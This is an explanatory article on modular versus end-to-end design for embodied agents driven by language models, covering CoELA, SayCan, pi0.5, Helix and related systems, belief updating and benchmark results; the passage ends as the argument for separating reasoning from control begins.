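# Modular and end-to-end design for embodied agents driven by language models, and the separation of reasoning from control

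## Embodied agents and the two ways to build them

An embodied agent is a program that senses and acts through a real or simulated body, so its actions change what it senses next. The body may be a humanoid robot, a robotic arm or a figure in a simulated house. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied AI* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024) contrasts embodied agents with conversational AI, which works mainly with text, and names robots as one of the most prominent kinds of body.

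Since the early 2020s, many engineers have built embodied agents around large language models, which contain much general knowledge about everyday tasks, such as that milk belongs in the fridge and that the fridge door has to be opened first. Connecting this knowledge to a moving body is difficult, and there are two well-known ways to do it. In a modular design, separate parts for seeing, remembering, planning and moving exchange messages in a defined, readable format, and an engineer can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. In an end-to-end design, one network turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and training adjusts the whole network together using one training signal. Many systems fall between the two, and the labels "modular" and "end-to-end" describe their contents poorly.

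### The closed loop

Two agents, Alice and Bob, have to put away groceries. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) simulate this chore in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*. The agents have 250 time steps to meet a goal made up of three to five conditions, such as an apple in the fridge and a pudding in the fridge. In one step, an agent can walk towards an object or a room, turn by 30 degrees, grasp something, open or close a container, put down what it holds, or send its partner a message of up to 500 characters. Each of these is a primitive action, the smallest action that the body or simulator accepts.

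Suppose Alice's program receives an image of the kitchen with the fridge shut and an apple on the counter. It selects "walk towards the apple", the simulator moves the body, and a new image arrives from closer to the counter. The simulator accepts a grasp only at close range, so a grasp that would have failed a moment earlier will now work. On a real robot the apple might slip, in which case the next image would show it on the floor and the program could select a different action. This cycle of observing, deciding and acting is a closed loop. In open-loop execution, the agent instead works through a fixed list of actions without looking at the results.

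Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, write the loop out as an algorithm for a robot arm under a language model. The program observes once. It then acts, receives a new observation together with feedback on how the action went, and adds the command and its result to a history:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ∥ (uₜ, zₜ)

Here uₜ is the command at turn t, zₜ is its result, and ∥ means "append". When the model judges the task complete, the program runs the environment's test of success. It stops if the test succeeds, and otherwise continues acting until it reaches its step limit. It helps to keep the test separate from the model's judgement because a model can mistake an unfinished task for a finished one.

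Neither Alice nor Bob sees the whole home. In one of the two settings that Zhang, Du and colleagues use, an agent receives a list of every object in its own room and nothing about the objects elsewhere. In the other it has to work mainly from a colour image and a depth image taken from its own viewpoint. This condition is partial observability: the observations leave part of the true state of the world hidden. The agent therefore needs a belief, its current estimate of what it cannot see, including what other agents know and intend. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, give the standard formula,

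bₜ = p(xₜ | hₜ),

the probability of each possible hidden state xₜ given the history hₜ of all observations and actions so far. Many agents that run on language models never compute such a distribution. A map, a list of last-seen positions or the bare history does the same job less exactly.

An agent's beliefs can also become outdated. If Bob moves the juice while Alice is in another room, Alice's record still places it on the table. A message from Bob would correct the record, but sending it uses up a step in which he could have carried something. In the formal model of Zhang, Du and colleagues, sending a message is therefore an action with its own cost, and each agent's observation includes both its sensor data and its teammates' messages. No central controller sees everything, so each agent has to decide for itself what to do and whether a message is worth the time.

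A task's horizon is the number of steps from start to finish, here at most 250. The number depends heavily on what counts as a step. Five minutes of humanoid movement at 200 commands per second is 60,000 steps if each command counts as one, but it might be only a dozen if each step is a subgoal, a short task such as "pick up the juice". When roboticists call a task long-horizon, they usually mean that it has many stages, whichever unit they count in.

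### Policies and the models that supply them

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations so far and its task to its next action. In symbols, it is π(aₜ | hₜ, c), the probability of action aₜ given the history hₜ and a task description c, such as an instruction in English. An action can be almost anything the control interface accepts, such as a target position for a gripper, a small change in one joint, or a step along a corridor. Many recent policies output an action chunk, which is a sequence of several future actions, all at once. A flat policy is a single model that receives the whole instruction and outputs movements, with no planner above it.

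The control rate is the number of commands per second that reach the body, in hertz (Hz). It does not measure how fast the agent reasons. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) treats the two as separate quantities, because a fast controller can keep applying actions while a language model is still working out the next command. The two rates can differ even more when a model produces actions in groups, called chunks. *GR00T N1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model for humanoid robots that produces 16 actions at a time. At its rate of 120 Hz, a full chunk lasts about 0.13 seconds, during which the network does not have to supply new actions. A simulator can even stop its clock while a model computes, so that slow reasoning takes up no simulated time, but in a real kitchen time keeps passing.

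These systems commonly use three kinds of model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. It can generate text by sampling one piece at a time, or score text it is given. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input and outputs text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is trained on robot data to turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

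*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the step from VLM to VLA. In March 2023, Google announced PaLM-E, a VLM that produced robot commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller model on the robot translated the English into low-level commands. For RT-2, announced that July, the team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to control the robot directly. Given a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, RT-2 outputs a string like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Three of the numbers give the gripper's position, three its rotation, and one how far to open it. The arm moves a few inches, the model receives a new image, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one task.

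Definitions of VLA vary. Ma and colleagues apply the term to any model that takes in vision and language and produces robot actions, which would include a general-purpose language model that moves an arm without any robot training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models fine-tuned to map robot observations to actions. The narrower definition is more useful because it separates two kinds of system that may output identical commands for very different reasons.

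### Two labels, three questions

The usual classification divides embodied agents into modular and end-to-end designs. *Generative AI in Embodied Systems* (Wan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists six building blocks of an embodied agent: sensing, planning, communication, memory, reflection and execution. The paper calls a single agent "modularized" if it joins such blocks into a pipeline and "end-to-end" if a model outputs the actions directly. But it classifies Octo as end-to-end, even though its own table describes Octo as a vision-language model plus an execution policy, which sounds like two blocks in a pipeline.

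Other authors disagree about how to classify individual systems. Mehta and colleagues place GR00T N1 among the modular architectures because a separate action head turns the output of its VLM into movements. NVIDIA calls the same model "jointly trained end-to-end". The survey also classes Physical Intelligence's π0.5 as modular, while Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), who built it, call it an end-to-end system in *π0.5*. The labels are compatible because the survey describes how the parts fit together, while the makers describe how they learned.

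It helps to ask three questions instead, each with its own yes or no.

A system has *readable parts* if it has distinct parts that exchange messages a person can read. For example, a planner, which decides in broad terms what to do next, might pass "put the apple in the fridge" to a controller, which turns such decisions into movements. An engineer can log that sentence, check whether it was sensible, and swap the controller for a better one that accepts the same sentence. The messages can also be numbers with a fixed meaning, such as distances in centimetres.

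The parts of an agent undergo *joint training* if an error in the movements can, during training, change the part that chose what to do. If Alice's hand keeps missing the apple and training corrects only the hand, the parts are not jointly trained.

A system decides at *two speeds* if a fast part keeps choosing actions from new observations of the scene while a slower part's decision remains in effect. The definition requires observations of the scene because robots commonly have a quick motor loop that holds the joints in their target positions, and counting that loop would hardly distinguish one design from another. If the slow part sets subgoals for the fast one, the system uses two-level control, whether or not the two parts were trained together.

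CoELA, the agent that Zhang, Du and colleagues built for the grocery chore, is clearly modular. It has five modules, including a language model that picks plans and a path-finding algorithm that moves the body to its destination. Its parts are readable, run at two speeds and were not trained together. RT-2 is clearly end-to-end. It is a single network with no readable parts, trained as a whole, and it runs at one speed, making a new decision with each image.

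### Four hard cases

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which a language model helps a mobile kitchen robot choose its next action from a list of skills. Each skill is a short behaviour, such as picking up a can, with a text label. Given an instruction i, the language model scores every label ℓ on the list instead of writing a plan freely. The score, p(ℓ | i), is the probability that the skill is a sensible next step. A separate learned function estimates p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state s. SayCan multiplies the two probabilities, runs the skill with the highest product, appends its label to the text and scores the list again, until "done" ranks highest. If the instruction is to put away groceries, "pick up the apple" may have a high p(ℓ | i) but still have a low product because no apple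 is in view.

SayCan has readable parts, since the language model's choice is a phrase from a known list. The parts were not trained jointly. The engineers trained the skills from demonstrations and by trial and error, and used the planning model as it was. SayCan also runs at two speeds. The language model chooses once per skill, while the skill's own network keeps choosing movements of the gripper and the base until it outputs a "terminate" action. That action is SayCan's termination rule, which determines when the controller returns the decision to the planner. Although the agent as a whole is modular, each skill uses a single network to turn images into movements, so a modular agent can have end-to-end components.

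**One network that writes a subgoal and then moves.** At run time π0.5 first produces a short text, such as "pick up the plate", and then a chunk of movements to carry it out. Black and colleagues factor the policy accordingly. With o for the observation, ℓ for the overall instruction, ℓ′ for the subgoal and A for the chunk,

π(A, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = π(A | o, ℓ′) · π(ℓ′ | o, ℓ).

The movements depend on ℓ′ and the observation, and no longer directly on ℓ, so the instruction can affect them only through a phrase that a person can read, as in SayCan. But the same model supplies both factors. Although a smaller set of weights inside it specialises in movements, there is no separate planner to replace. On the strict wording, the answer for readable parts is therefore no, because the parts are not distinct even though the message between them is readable. The answer for joint training is yes, because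 one model is trained on both examples labelled with subgoals and examples of movements. The answer for two speeds is also yes, because the subgoal step runs less often than the movement step.

**A slow and a fast network trained jointly.** In a version of the grocery chore from Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, two robots put away items that neither has handled before, following prompts such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right". Figure's *Helix* describes the model behind them, which consists of two networks. A VLM with 7 billion parameters runs at 7 to 9 Hz and condenses the scene and the instruction into one vector, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A network of 80 million parameters takes in that vector with the latest images and outputs movements at 200 Hz. Training also adjusts the VLM, by passing corrections for errors in the movements back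 through the vector. The model therefore has joint training and two speeds. It lacks readable parts, but for the opposite reason to π0.5, because its parts are distinct but no one can read what passes between them.

GR00T N1 has the same three answers, with a VLM at 10 Hz and an action module at 120 Hz, but the language component of its VLM stays frozen throughout, so joint training is evidently a matter of degree. The term applies even more loosely to the successor to Helix. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents "a single neural system" with an added third network, which keeps the robot balanced at 1,000 Hz. Figure trained that network entirely in simulation, on recorded human motion. It receives target joint positions, which are defined quantities, so this link is readable even though the one at the top of the system is not.

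**A language model that outputs gripper positions.** In the autumn of 2026, several groups connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to robot arms with no VLA in between. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' version, the model outputs a target position, a rotation and a gripper opening for one or both arms. Ordinary software rejects impossible targets and computes the joint angles that would bring the gripper there (inverse kinematics). It then plans a path, executes it at 25 Hz, and returns the next observation and the distance by which the arm missed. Zhou and colleagues' software is similar, but takes a displacement in metres from the gripper's current position.

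This design has readable parts, since the message between them is a position in space and either side can be replaced. It has no joint training, because the language model's weights stay fixed and the geometry involves no learning. Whether it has two speeds is less clear-cut. Commands reach the joints faster than the model issues targets, but nothing below the model observes the apple again until the movement is over, so by the test above there is only one speed of decision. The Galbot Team makes a similar distinction, calling this arrangement "direct" control and reserving "hybrid" for systems that add a learned policy or a learned whole-body controller. The model can also write some of the software itself. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a group signing as the Joint Research Team, describes GPT-6 Astra preparing for a task by studying demonstrations and writing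 helper programs, some of which do the inverse kinematics. The model and these programs are still separate parts.

Readable parts and joint training are compatible in principle, although none of these cases combines them. Mehta and colleagues note that a system can stay modular in architecture while training signals pass between its components. Zhou and colleagues mention an example, Cortex, which connects a planner to a VLA through a structured subtask interface and takes execution into account in training. Some systems that run at two speeds are trained jointly and others are not. An experiment that compares a "modular" agent with an "end-to-end" one is therefore likely to change two or three of these properties at once, and readers cannot tell from the scores which one caused the difference.

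| Case | Readable parts | Joint training | Two speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA (plain modular agent) | Yes | No | Yes |
| RT-2 (flat policy) | No | Yes | No |
| SayCan: language model chooses from a list of skills | Yes | No | Yes |
| π0.5: one network writes a subgoal, then moves | No (readable message, one network) | Yes | Yes |
| Helix, GR00T N1: slow and fast networks | No (distinct parts, unreadable message) | Yes (partly frozen in GR00T N1) | Yes |
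| GPT-6 Astra with inverse kinematics | Yes | No | No (fast commands, one speed of decision) |

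## The modules, followed through one decision

Besides the grocery chore, CoELA works on ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT), in which Alice and Bob have 3,000 frames of simulated time to carry ten scattered objects to a bed. Each can hold two things at once, and a basket or tray holding up to three objects counts as one thing. Zhang and colleagues, who built CoELA, print in full a decision Alice makes at frame 1,313. Five objects are on the bed, and two pens, two iPods and a lighter still have to be delivered. Alice is in the bedroom with empty hands. She has seen a pen in one living room, a wicker basket in another, and two iPods in the office, where she also last saw Bob. She has not yet found the lighter or the second pen, or explored the kitchen.

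Five modules lead from this situation to Alice's next movement: perception (the observation part), memory, communication, planning and execution.

### The problem in symbols

Alice and Bob share a goal, but each decides alone and on partial information. The formal name for such a problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Zhang and colleagues add messages to it and define it by ten items,

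(n, S, {Σᵢ}, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, G, R, γ, h).

There are n agents, and S is the set of possible states of the home. Σᵢ contains the messages that agent i can send. Its actions, Aᵢ = Aᵢᵂ ∪ Aᵢᶜ, either change the world (W) or communicate (C). Its observations, Oᵢ = Oᵢᵂ × Oᵢᶜ, pair its sensor readings with the messages it receives. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the agents' joint action a turns state s into state s′. G lists the subgoals, R is the team's shared reward, which includes a penalty for every action, γ discounts later rewards, and h is the time limit.

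The union sign in Aᵢ represents the trade-off from the grocery chore, where sending a message uses up a step. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a message also arrives one step after the agent sends it, which makes talking even less attractive.

Nobody can solve such problems exactly in a reasonable time, except in small cases. Alice's best action depends on everything Bob might know and do, and his depends on her in the same way. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses language models in place of the calculations that would take too long. CoELA does much the same with less mathematics.

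### From images to a floor plan

The simulator gives Alice's program a colour image and a depth image, both 512 pixels square. Mask R-CNN, an image-recognition network, outlines and names the objects it recognises in the colour image. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 53,000 images from the training scenes. The depth image gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows, so the program can place every outlined object in three-dimensional space. It then flattens the result into a floor plan with cells 12.5 centimetres wide. For each cell, the plan stores what is there, whether something blocks the way, and whether Alice has explored it.

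The perception module passes on names, positions and states (for example, that Bob is in the office and holds nothing), but not the images. If Mask R-CNN fails to detect the lighter, the later modules cannot find it, because CoELA's language model works only from text.

### Memory as a record, belief as an estimate

CoELA has three kinds of memory, modelled on human long-term memory. Semantic memory holds facts, including the floor plan, the progress of the task, what Alice is holding and where she last saw Bob. Episodic memory holds her most recent actions and the latest messages. Procedural memory, which stays fixed during a run, holds the code for carrying out each kind of plan and the weights of the neural networks.

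All of this is a record of what Alice has seen, done and heard, and it can go out of date, as her record of the juice did. Her entry for the two iPods stays the same even if Bob is picking them up. A belief is an estimate of the present, so it should change even when she sees nothing new.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, give the standard rule for updating a belief, the Bayesian filter:

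b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′ after the joint action a and the observation o′. The sum on the right is the prediction step, which estimates where things have gone since the last update. The factor O is the probability of observing o′ if s′ is the true state, and multiplying by it is the measurement step. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

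Take one of the iPods, with invented numbers. Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to the iPod being in the office and 0.1 to Bob having taken it. Suppose that, if it is still there, Bob takes it during the next stretch of time with probability 0.3. The prediction step gives

office: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
taken: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

Alice's confidence has fallen by almost a third, although she has observed nothing. She then looks into the office and sees no iPod. Suppose that when an iPod is present, her recognition network misses it 20% of the time. The measurement step then gives 0.63 × 0.2 = 0.126 for "office" and 0.37 × 1 = 0.37 for "taken". Scaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.25 and 0.75.

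Suppose instead that she doesn't walk across the home, and Bob sends her a message saying the iPod is still in the office. If he would send this message with probability 0.9 when the iPod is there and 0.05 when it isn't, multiplying by her prior beliefs of 0.63 and 0.37 gives 0.567 and 0.0185. Her belief in "office" therefore rises to 0.97.

CoELA does not calculate any of this, so its language model has to infer from the text of the record which entries may be out of date. Messages in the dialogue history may also contradict the floor plan beside them.

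CoBel-World, by Wang and colleagues, lies between the formula and the bare record. It writes beliefs in a fixed notation and has a language model update them. A zero-order belief is about the world, such as that Bob is holding a banana. A first-order belief is about what another agent believes. If Bob reports an apple in the bedroom, Alice stores that Bob believes it is there. The model then predicts how both kinds of belief will develop and what Bob is likely to do next.

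In an ablation (an experiment that removes a part to see what it contributes) on the household benchmark with the grocery chore, removing the updating and prediction raised the average from 52 steps to 68. Replacing the notation with ordinary prose raised it only to 55. The component that handles updating and prediction also decides when to send messages, so the larger increase is not due to belief alone.

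Written beliefs can go wrong in ways that numerical ones would not. In one log, Alice wrote that she would continue exploring the office and transport objects to the bed, and Bob's model inferred that Alice believed the bed was in the office. In another, Bob predicted that the kitchen would hold the oranges and bread. Wang and colleagues count this as an error because the simulator places items at random, although elsewhere they describe the placements in TDW-MAT as realistic. If the placements are realistic, Bob's guess was a sensible prior.

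### Working out what a partner wants

Beliefs about a partner's goal follow the same rule as beliefs about an iPod. Mangalindan and colleagues test this in a building game. A person and a robot arm take turns placing nine coloured pieces in a grid of 4 × 4 × 4 cells. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both pictures. The robot's belief about the person's picture g changes with each piece of evidence eₜ, such as a placement or a remark:

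bₜ₊₁(g) = q(eₜ | g) bₜ(g) / Σₖ q(eₜ | k) bₜ(k).

The sum runs over all candidate pictures k. The hard part is computing q, the probability that a person with goal g would act this way. This probability also depends on the game so far, which the formula here leaves out. Older methods treat the person as a slightly noisy optimiser, which may mean solving a separate planning problem for every candidate goal. Mangalindan and colleagues instead use a language model in two steps. For each candidate picture, the model first predicts which moves a person with that picture would plausibly make. It then rates how well those predictions match the moves the person actually made, and this rating is used in place of q.

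The robot considers four candidate pictures and starts with a belief of 0.25 in each. Suppose the person's first moves match the pictures to degrees of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Because the starting beliefs are equal and the degrees sum to 1, the new beliefs are the same four numbers. If the next moves match to the same degrees, the belief in the leading picture rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.86.

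Five graduate students played against three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with goal inference and 6.4 without it, which is weak evidence that the inference helped, given only five players. The average belief in the correct picture rose at each update, but the games were so short that only two updates took place. The third version used a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), and four of the five players gave up on it in frustration. The ranking was different in simulated games without people. Two reinforcement-learning policies finished every game in 5 steps, while two language-model planners finished 60% of games and needed 12 steps. The learned policies evidently worked well with partners trained alongside them, but badly with partners they hadn't trained with.

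### What to say, and when

Back in the bedroom, CoELA's communication module turns Alice's memory into a text prompt containing the task rules, the goal, the current state, her recent actions and the recent dialogue. The prompt also includes an instruction to keep the message accurate, helpful and brief. Every dialogue opens with two preset messages in which Alice and Bob promise to report what they find and ask for help when necessary. GPT-4, the language model behind CoELA, then drafts a message. In the draft at frame 1,313, Alice lists what she has delivered and found, asks Bob to collect the iPods and explore the office, and says she will fetch the pen and the basket.

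CoELA drafts Alice's message before deciding whether to send it. The draft goes to the planning module as one option among several, so the planner can weigh the actual wording against the other things Alice could do. This takes a model call for a draft that she may never send, in addition to the call for planning.

CoELA's planner has no explicit measure of what a message is worth. The system of Seo and colleagues, PCE, adds one. It goes through a language model's reasoning for unstated assumptions, such as "the iPod is still in the office", and arranges them in a decision tree. Each path through the tree is a scenario that ends in an action, which may be a message. PCE scores each one by

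score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost.

A language model estimates the likelihood, which is the probability of the scenario, and the gain, which is how far the action would advance the goal if the scenario holds. The cost grows with the walking distance or the length of the message, and λ sets its weight.

In the iPod example, again with invented numbers and λ = 1, suppose walking to the office has a gain of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3. At a belief of 0.63, walking scores 0.63 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.20. Asking Bob might have a likelihood of 0.9 (that he knows the answer), a gain of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, for a score of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, so Alice should ask. At a belief of 0.97, walking scores 0.48, so she should go without asking.

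With GPT-4o mini as the model, Seo and colleagues measured an average of 42.8 steps and 1.7 messages for PCE on the household benchmark, against 60.4 steps and 9.9 messages for CoELA. The benefit seems to come from choosing when to send messages rather than from sending fewer. In the same paper, PCE without its decision tree sent only 0.26 messages on average but needed 46.8 steps. On TDW-MAT with the open model GPT-OSS 20B, PCE sent slightly more messages than CoELA and still delivered 81% of the objects, against 55% for CoELA.

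People also appear to prefer agents that send messages selectively. Twelve participants rated PCE above a version that never sent messages and one that sent a message before every physical action. They found the first version's intentions unclear, and the second disrupted their work. In a larger experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people cook burgers in real time with an agent driven by GPT-4o mini. Teams scored lowest when both sides could send messages. Both players could already see everything in the kitchen, so messages could add little beyond intentions, and the human had to stop cooking to send one. In half of the games, the agent also kept a written belief about its partner's habits, updated every 75 steps. This did not raise the score significantly, though people felt that the agent understood them better.

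### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

The planning module gets the same description of the situation, plus a list of everything Alice can do next. At frame 1,313 she has ten options: send the drafted message, fetch the pen, the basket or one of two iPods, or go to one of five rooms. Ordinary code compiles the list from the current state and the stored procedures, so every option is a plan that the execution module can attempt. The prompt ends with an instruction for GPT-4 to think step by step.

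GPT-4 chooses the pen because it is a target object. The choice is reasonable and fits what Alice had told Bob earlier. But the printed reasoning leaves out the distances to the rooms, whether Bob already has the iPods, and the basket, which would have let Alice carry more on each trip.

A list of options keeps a language model from proposing impossible actions, but also limits it to plans that a programmer foresaw. The building robot of Mangalindan and colleagues instead lets its model propose any placement, then uses a rule-based checker to test whether the piece is available, fits in the grid, avoids overlapping other pieces and has support. If the placement fails, the checker returns the reason and the model tries again.

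Once Alice has her plan, the execution module looks up the procedure for fetching an object. The A* path-finding algorithm computes the shortest route over the floor plan. The module then issues primitive actions, such as moving forward by half a metre or turning by 15 degrees, until Alice is close enough to grasp the pen. This can take many frames. Earlier in the same run, Alice decided at frame 585 to fetch a plastic basket and made her next decision at frame 880. In a new environment with different primitive actions, only the execution module's procedures need rewriting.

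### The first results

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments in May and September 2023. On TDW-MAT, they measured the transport rate, the share of target objects that the team delivers in time. They compared CoELA with a planner that chooses plans by hand-written rules and, like CoELA, navigates with A*. They repeated the test with perfect object recognition, using the simulator's own label for every object.

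| Team on TDW-MAT | Transport rate with Mask R-CNN | With perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|
| One rule-based planner | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Two rule-based planners | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| One rule-based planner and one CoELA (GPT-4) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Two CoELA agents (GPT-4) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Two CoELA agents (LLAMA-2) | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Two CoELA agents (fine-tuned LLAMA-2) | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A team of two CoELA agents delivered 71% of the objects, and a team of two rule-based planners delivered 61%. Perfect recognition raised each team's share by 14 percentage points, so on this benchmark the quality of the perception module mattered more than the choice between GPT-4 and hand-written rules.

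Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing just one module. LLAMA-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, did worse than the rules when it replaced GPT-4. They then fine-tuned it on 572 good examples, selected by hand from 2,000 recordings of GPT-4 in the same role. This nearly closed the gap without any change to the other modules.

On the household benchmark, Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH), two CoELA agents finished in 57 steps on average. Two planners that use tree search, a method that simulates many possible continuations before choosing, needed 75. With camera images instead of a ready-made list of objects, the CoELA agents needed 92 steps and the planners 103. Because of the expense, CoELA was run only once per condition on both benchmarks, while the older planners' figures are averages over five runs.

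The ablations show that some modules matter much more than others. Without memory, the agents took nearly twice as many steps. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, they made more errors about the state of the home and took longer. Without the execution module, GPT-4 had to choose every primitive action itself, which slowed the program greatly, and the agents struggled to finish any task in every trial. The test used a 2023 model that received the scene only as text, so it does not show what a later model with camera images could do.

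Removing communication made no significant difference when both agents were programs, but it mattered more when one was a person. Eight participants played 80 games of C-WAH, alone or with different partners, and rated each partner from 1 to 7. They gave CoELA an average trust score of 6.3 when it could talk and 4.7 when it could not, and the teams were also slower without messages. A communication module may therefore be worth having in a robot that works with people, even if it hardly affects the step count when programs work together.

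Zhang and colleagues also describe how CoELA fails. In one scene, Alice sees Bob with a container in one hand and a burger in the other, and sends him a message telling him to put the burger in the container, which he is already doing. Alice's planner reasons about whole plans and has no information about the movements that make them up, so it cannot recognise an action in progress. The model also miscounts the remaining objects and sometimes misreads the rules in its prompt. It can choose a plan that sounds sensible but involves a long walk, because the text prompt leaves out the layout of the home. The unrecognised action and the long walk come directly from the boundaries between modules, since the information existed in the agent or the simulator but never reached the planner.

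### CoELA with newer models

Later researchers have rerun CoELA many times, mostly as a baseline. *Improving Cooperation in Collaborative Embodied AI* (Suprabha, Nagesh and colleagues, 2025) kept the modules and changed only the prompts, testing four small open models on ten household tasks. The best combination of prompts told the planner to pick the most efficient action and the communication module to write only the message, following a short example. With Gemma 3, the average number of steps fell from 84.7 to 65.5, and with Llama 3.1 from 79.7 to 64.6. Mistral hardly improved, and DeepSeek r1 got worse, rising from 85.4 steps to 96.5. DeepSeek r1 also kept writing out its reasoning when the prompt told it not to. A prompt that suits one model may therefore harm another's performance, even with the same modules.

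CoELA did less well against rule-based planners when Wang and colleagues reran the comparison. On TDW-MAT, it delivered 80.7% of the objects with GPT-4o, 77.2% with Qwen3-32B and 62.9% with DeepSeek V3.2, while two rule-based planners delivered 75.8%. The planners' result is close to the 75% that the same kind of team reached with perfect recognition in 2023, so GPT-4o's result should probably be compared with GPT-4's 85%. DeepSeek V3.2 did worst although it was the newest of the three models. It tends to write at length, so it may have been hurt by the limit of 512 tokens (pieces of text) per answer that applied to all three.

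*LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) found still less of an advantage. With four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, CoELA's transport rate ranged from 0.61 to 0.73, below the 0.75 of a heuristic planner. Across the two studies, CoELA beat the hand-written planners with two of seven models.

The same paper tested CoELA on PARTNR-Dialog, a much larger set of household tasks, against a planner that never sends messages. The silent planner succeeded more often with all four language models. With Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, it completed 73% of tasks and CoELA completed 65%. *LLawCo* addresses this by training the language model on its own experience. The model derives five rules from its failed attempts, such as "Talk when necessary", and is then fine-tuned on successful attempts that follow the rules. The trained agents succeeded more often than the silent planner with three of the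 four models, but less often with the smallest, at 57% against 62%.

The rules strongly affect the decision to talk. In 100 test prompts from TDW-MAT, the model chose to send a message 55% of the time with no rules and 92% with the learned ones. Replacing "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action" lowered the share to 19%.

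## The argument for separating reasoning from control

CoELA struggled to finish any task once GPT-4 had to choose every primitive action itself. Failures like this one support a common argument that a language model should decide what to do and leave the movements to another mechanism. The argument has five premises:

1. Competence: language models plan well and control movement badly.
2. Speed: a large model takes seconds to answer, while a moving body needs commands many times a second.
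3. Data: text is abundant and robot demonstrations are scarce, and training a model on movements can damage its reasoning.
4. Search: choosing among subgoals leaves far fewer decisions than choosing among movements.
5. Reuse: one planner can serve several bodies.

Roboticists worried about speed and search long before language models existed, and the design they arrived at already had two levels.

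### From layered control to options

Planning programs of the early 1970s grouped actions into larger units, as Sutton, Precup and Singh note in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a mobile robot with a layered control system. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the one above steered it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors, so the robot kept avoiding obstacles even if a higher layer failed. The higher layers overrode some of the signals below them instead of sending plans down.

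Sutton and colleagues formalised the larger unit of action as an option, which has three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the agent may start the option, π is the policy it then follows, and β(s) is the probability that the option ends on reaching state s. An option for opening a door might start wherever a door is present, follow a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and end when the door is open. A second policy chooses among options, and chooses again only when the current option ends. A primitive action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the same planning methods work for both.

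Two-level control closely fits this description. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) treats the planner as the policy that chooses among options and the VLA as the policy that acts within each option.

### SayCan's choice among three skills

SayCan (Ahn et al., 2022) uses a language model to choose among skills. It multiplies the language model's score for each skill by the chance that the skill would succeed now. The paper shows that this product is proportional to the chance that the skill would advance the instruction, assuming that a skill that succeeds makes progress with a probability equal to the language model's score and that a skill that fails makes none.

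Suppose someone spills a drink and asks a robot for help. The robot is at a counter with an apple on it and no sponge in sight. Three of its skills might score as follows, using invented numbers.

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

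A robot that used only the language model's scores would reach for a sponge that isn't there, and one that used only the success estimates would choose the apple. The product of the two is highest for "find a sponge". Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85. With the first step now in its text, the language model might score picking up the sponge at 0.80, which gives a product of 0.68. The success estimate plays the role of an option's start set, but it is a probability instead of a yes or no.

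Of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan planned 84% correctly and carried out 74%. Without the success estimates, it planned 67% correctly. The difference was largest for the 11 instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it had already picked up the can. For these, the share of correct plans fell from 64% to 18%.

Ahn and colleagues also gave all 101 instructions in full directly to the network that performs the skills, and it completed none of them. It failed even at "Let go of the coke can", which needs only one skill. When a text-matching program first translated each instruction into the nearest known command, the network completed 60% of the one-skill requests but none of the others. Much of the failure on simple requests was therefore due to unfamiliar wording, so the comparison is weaker evidence for a planner than it first appears.

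### Premise 1: competence

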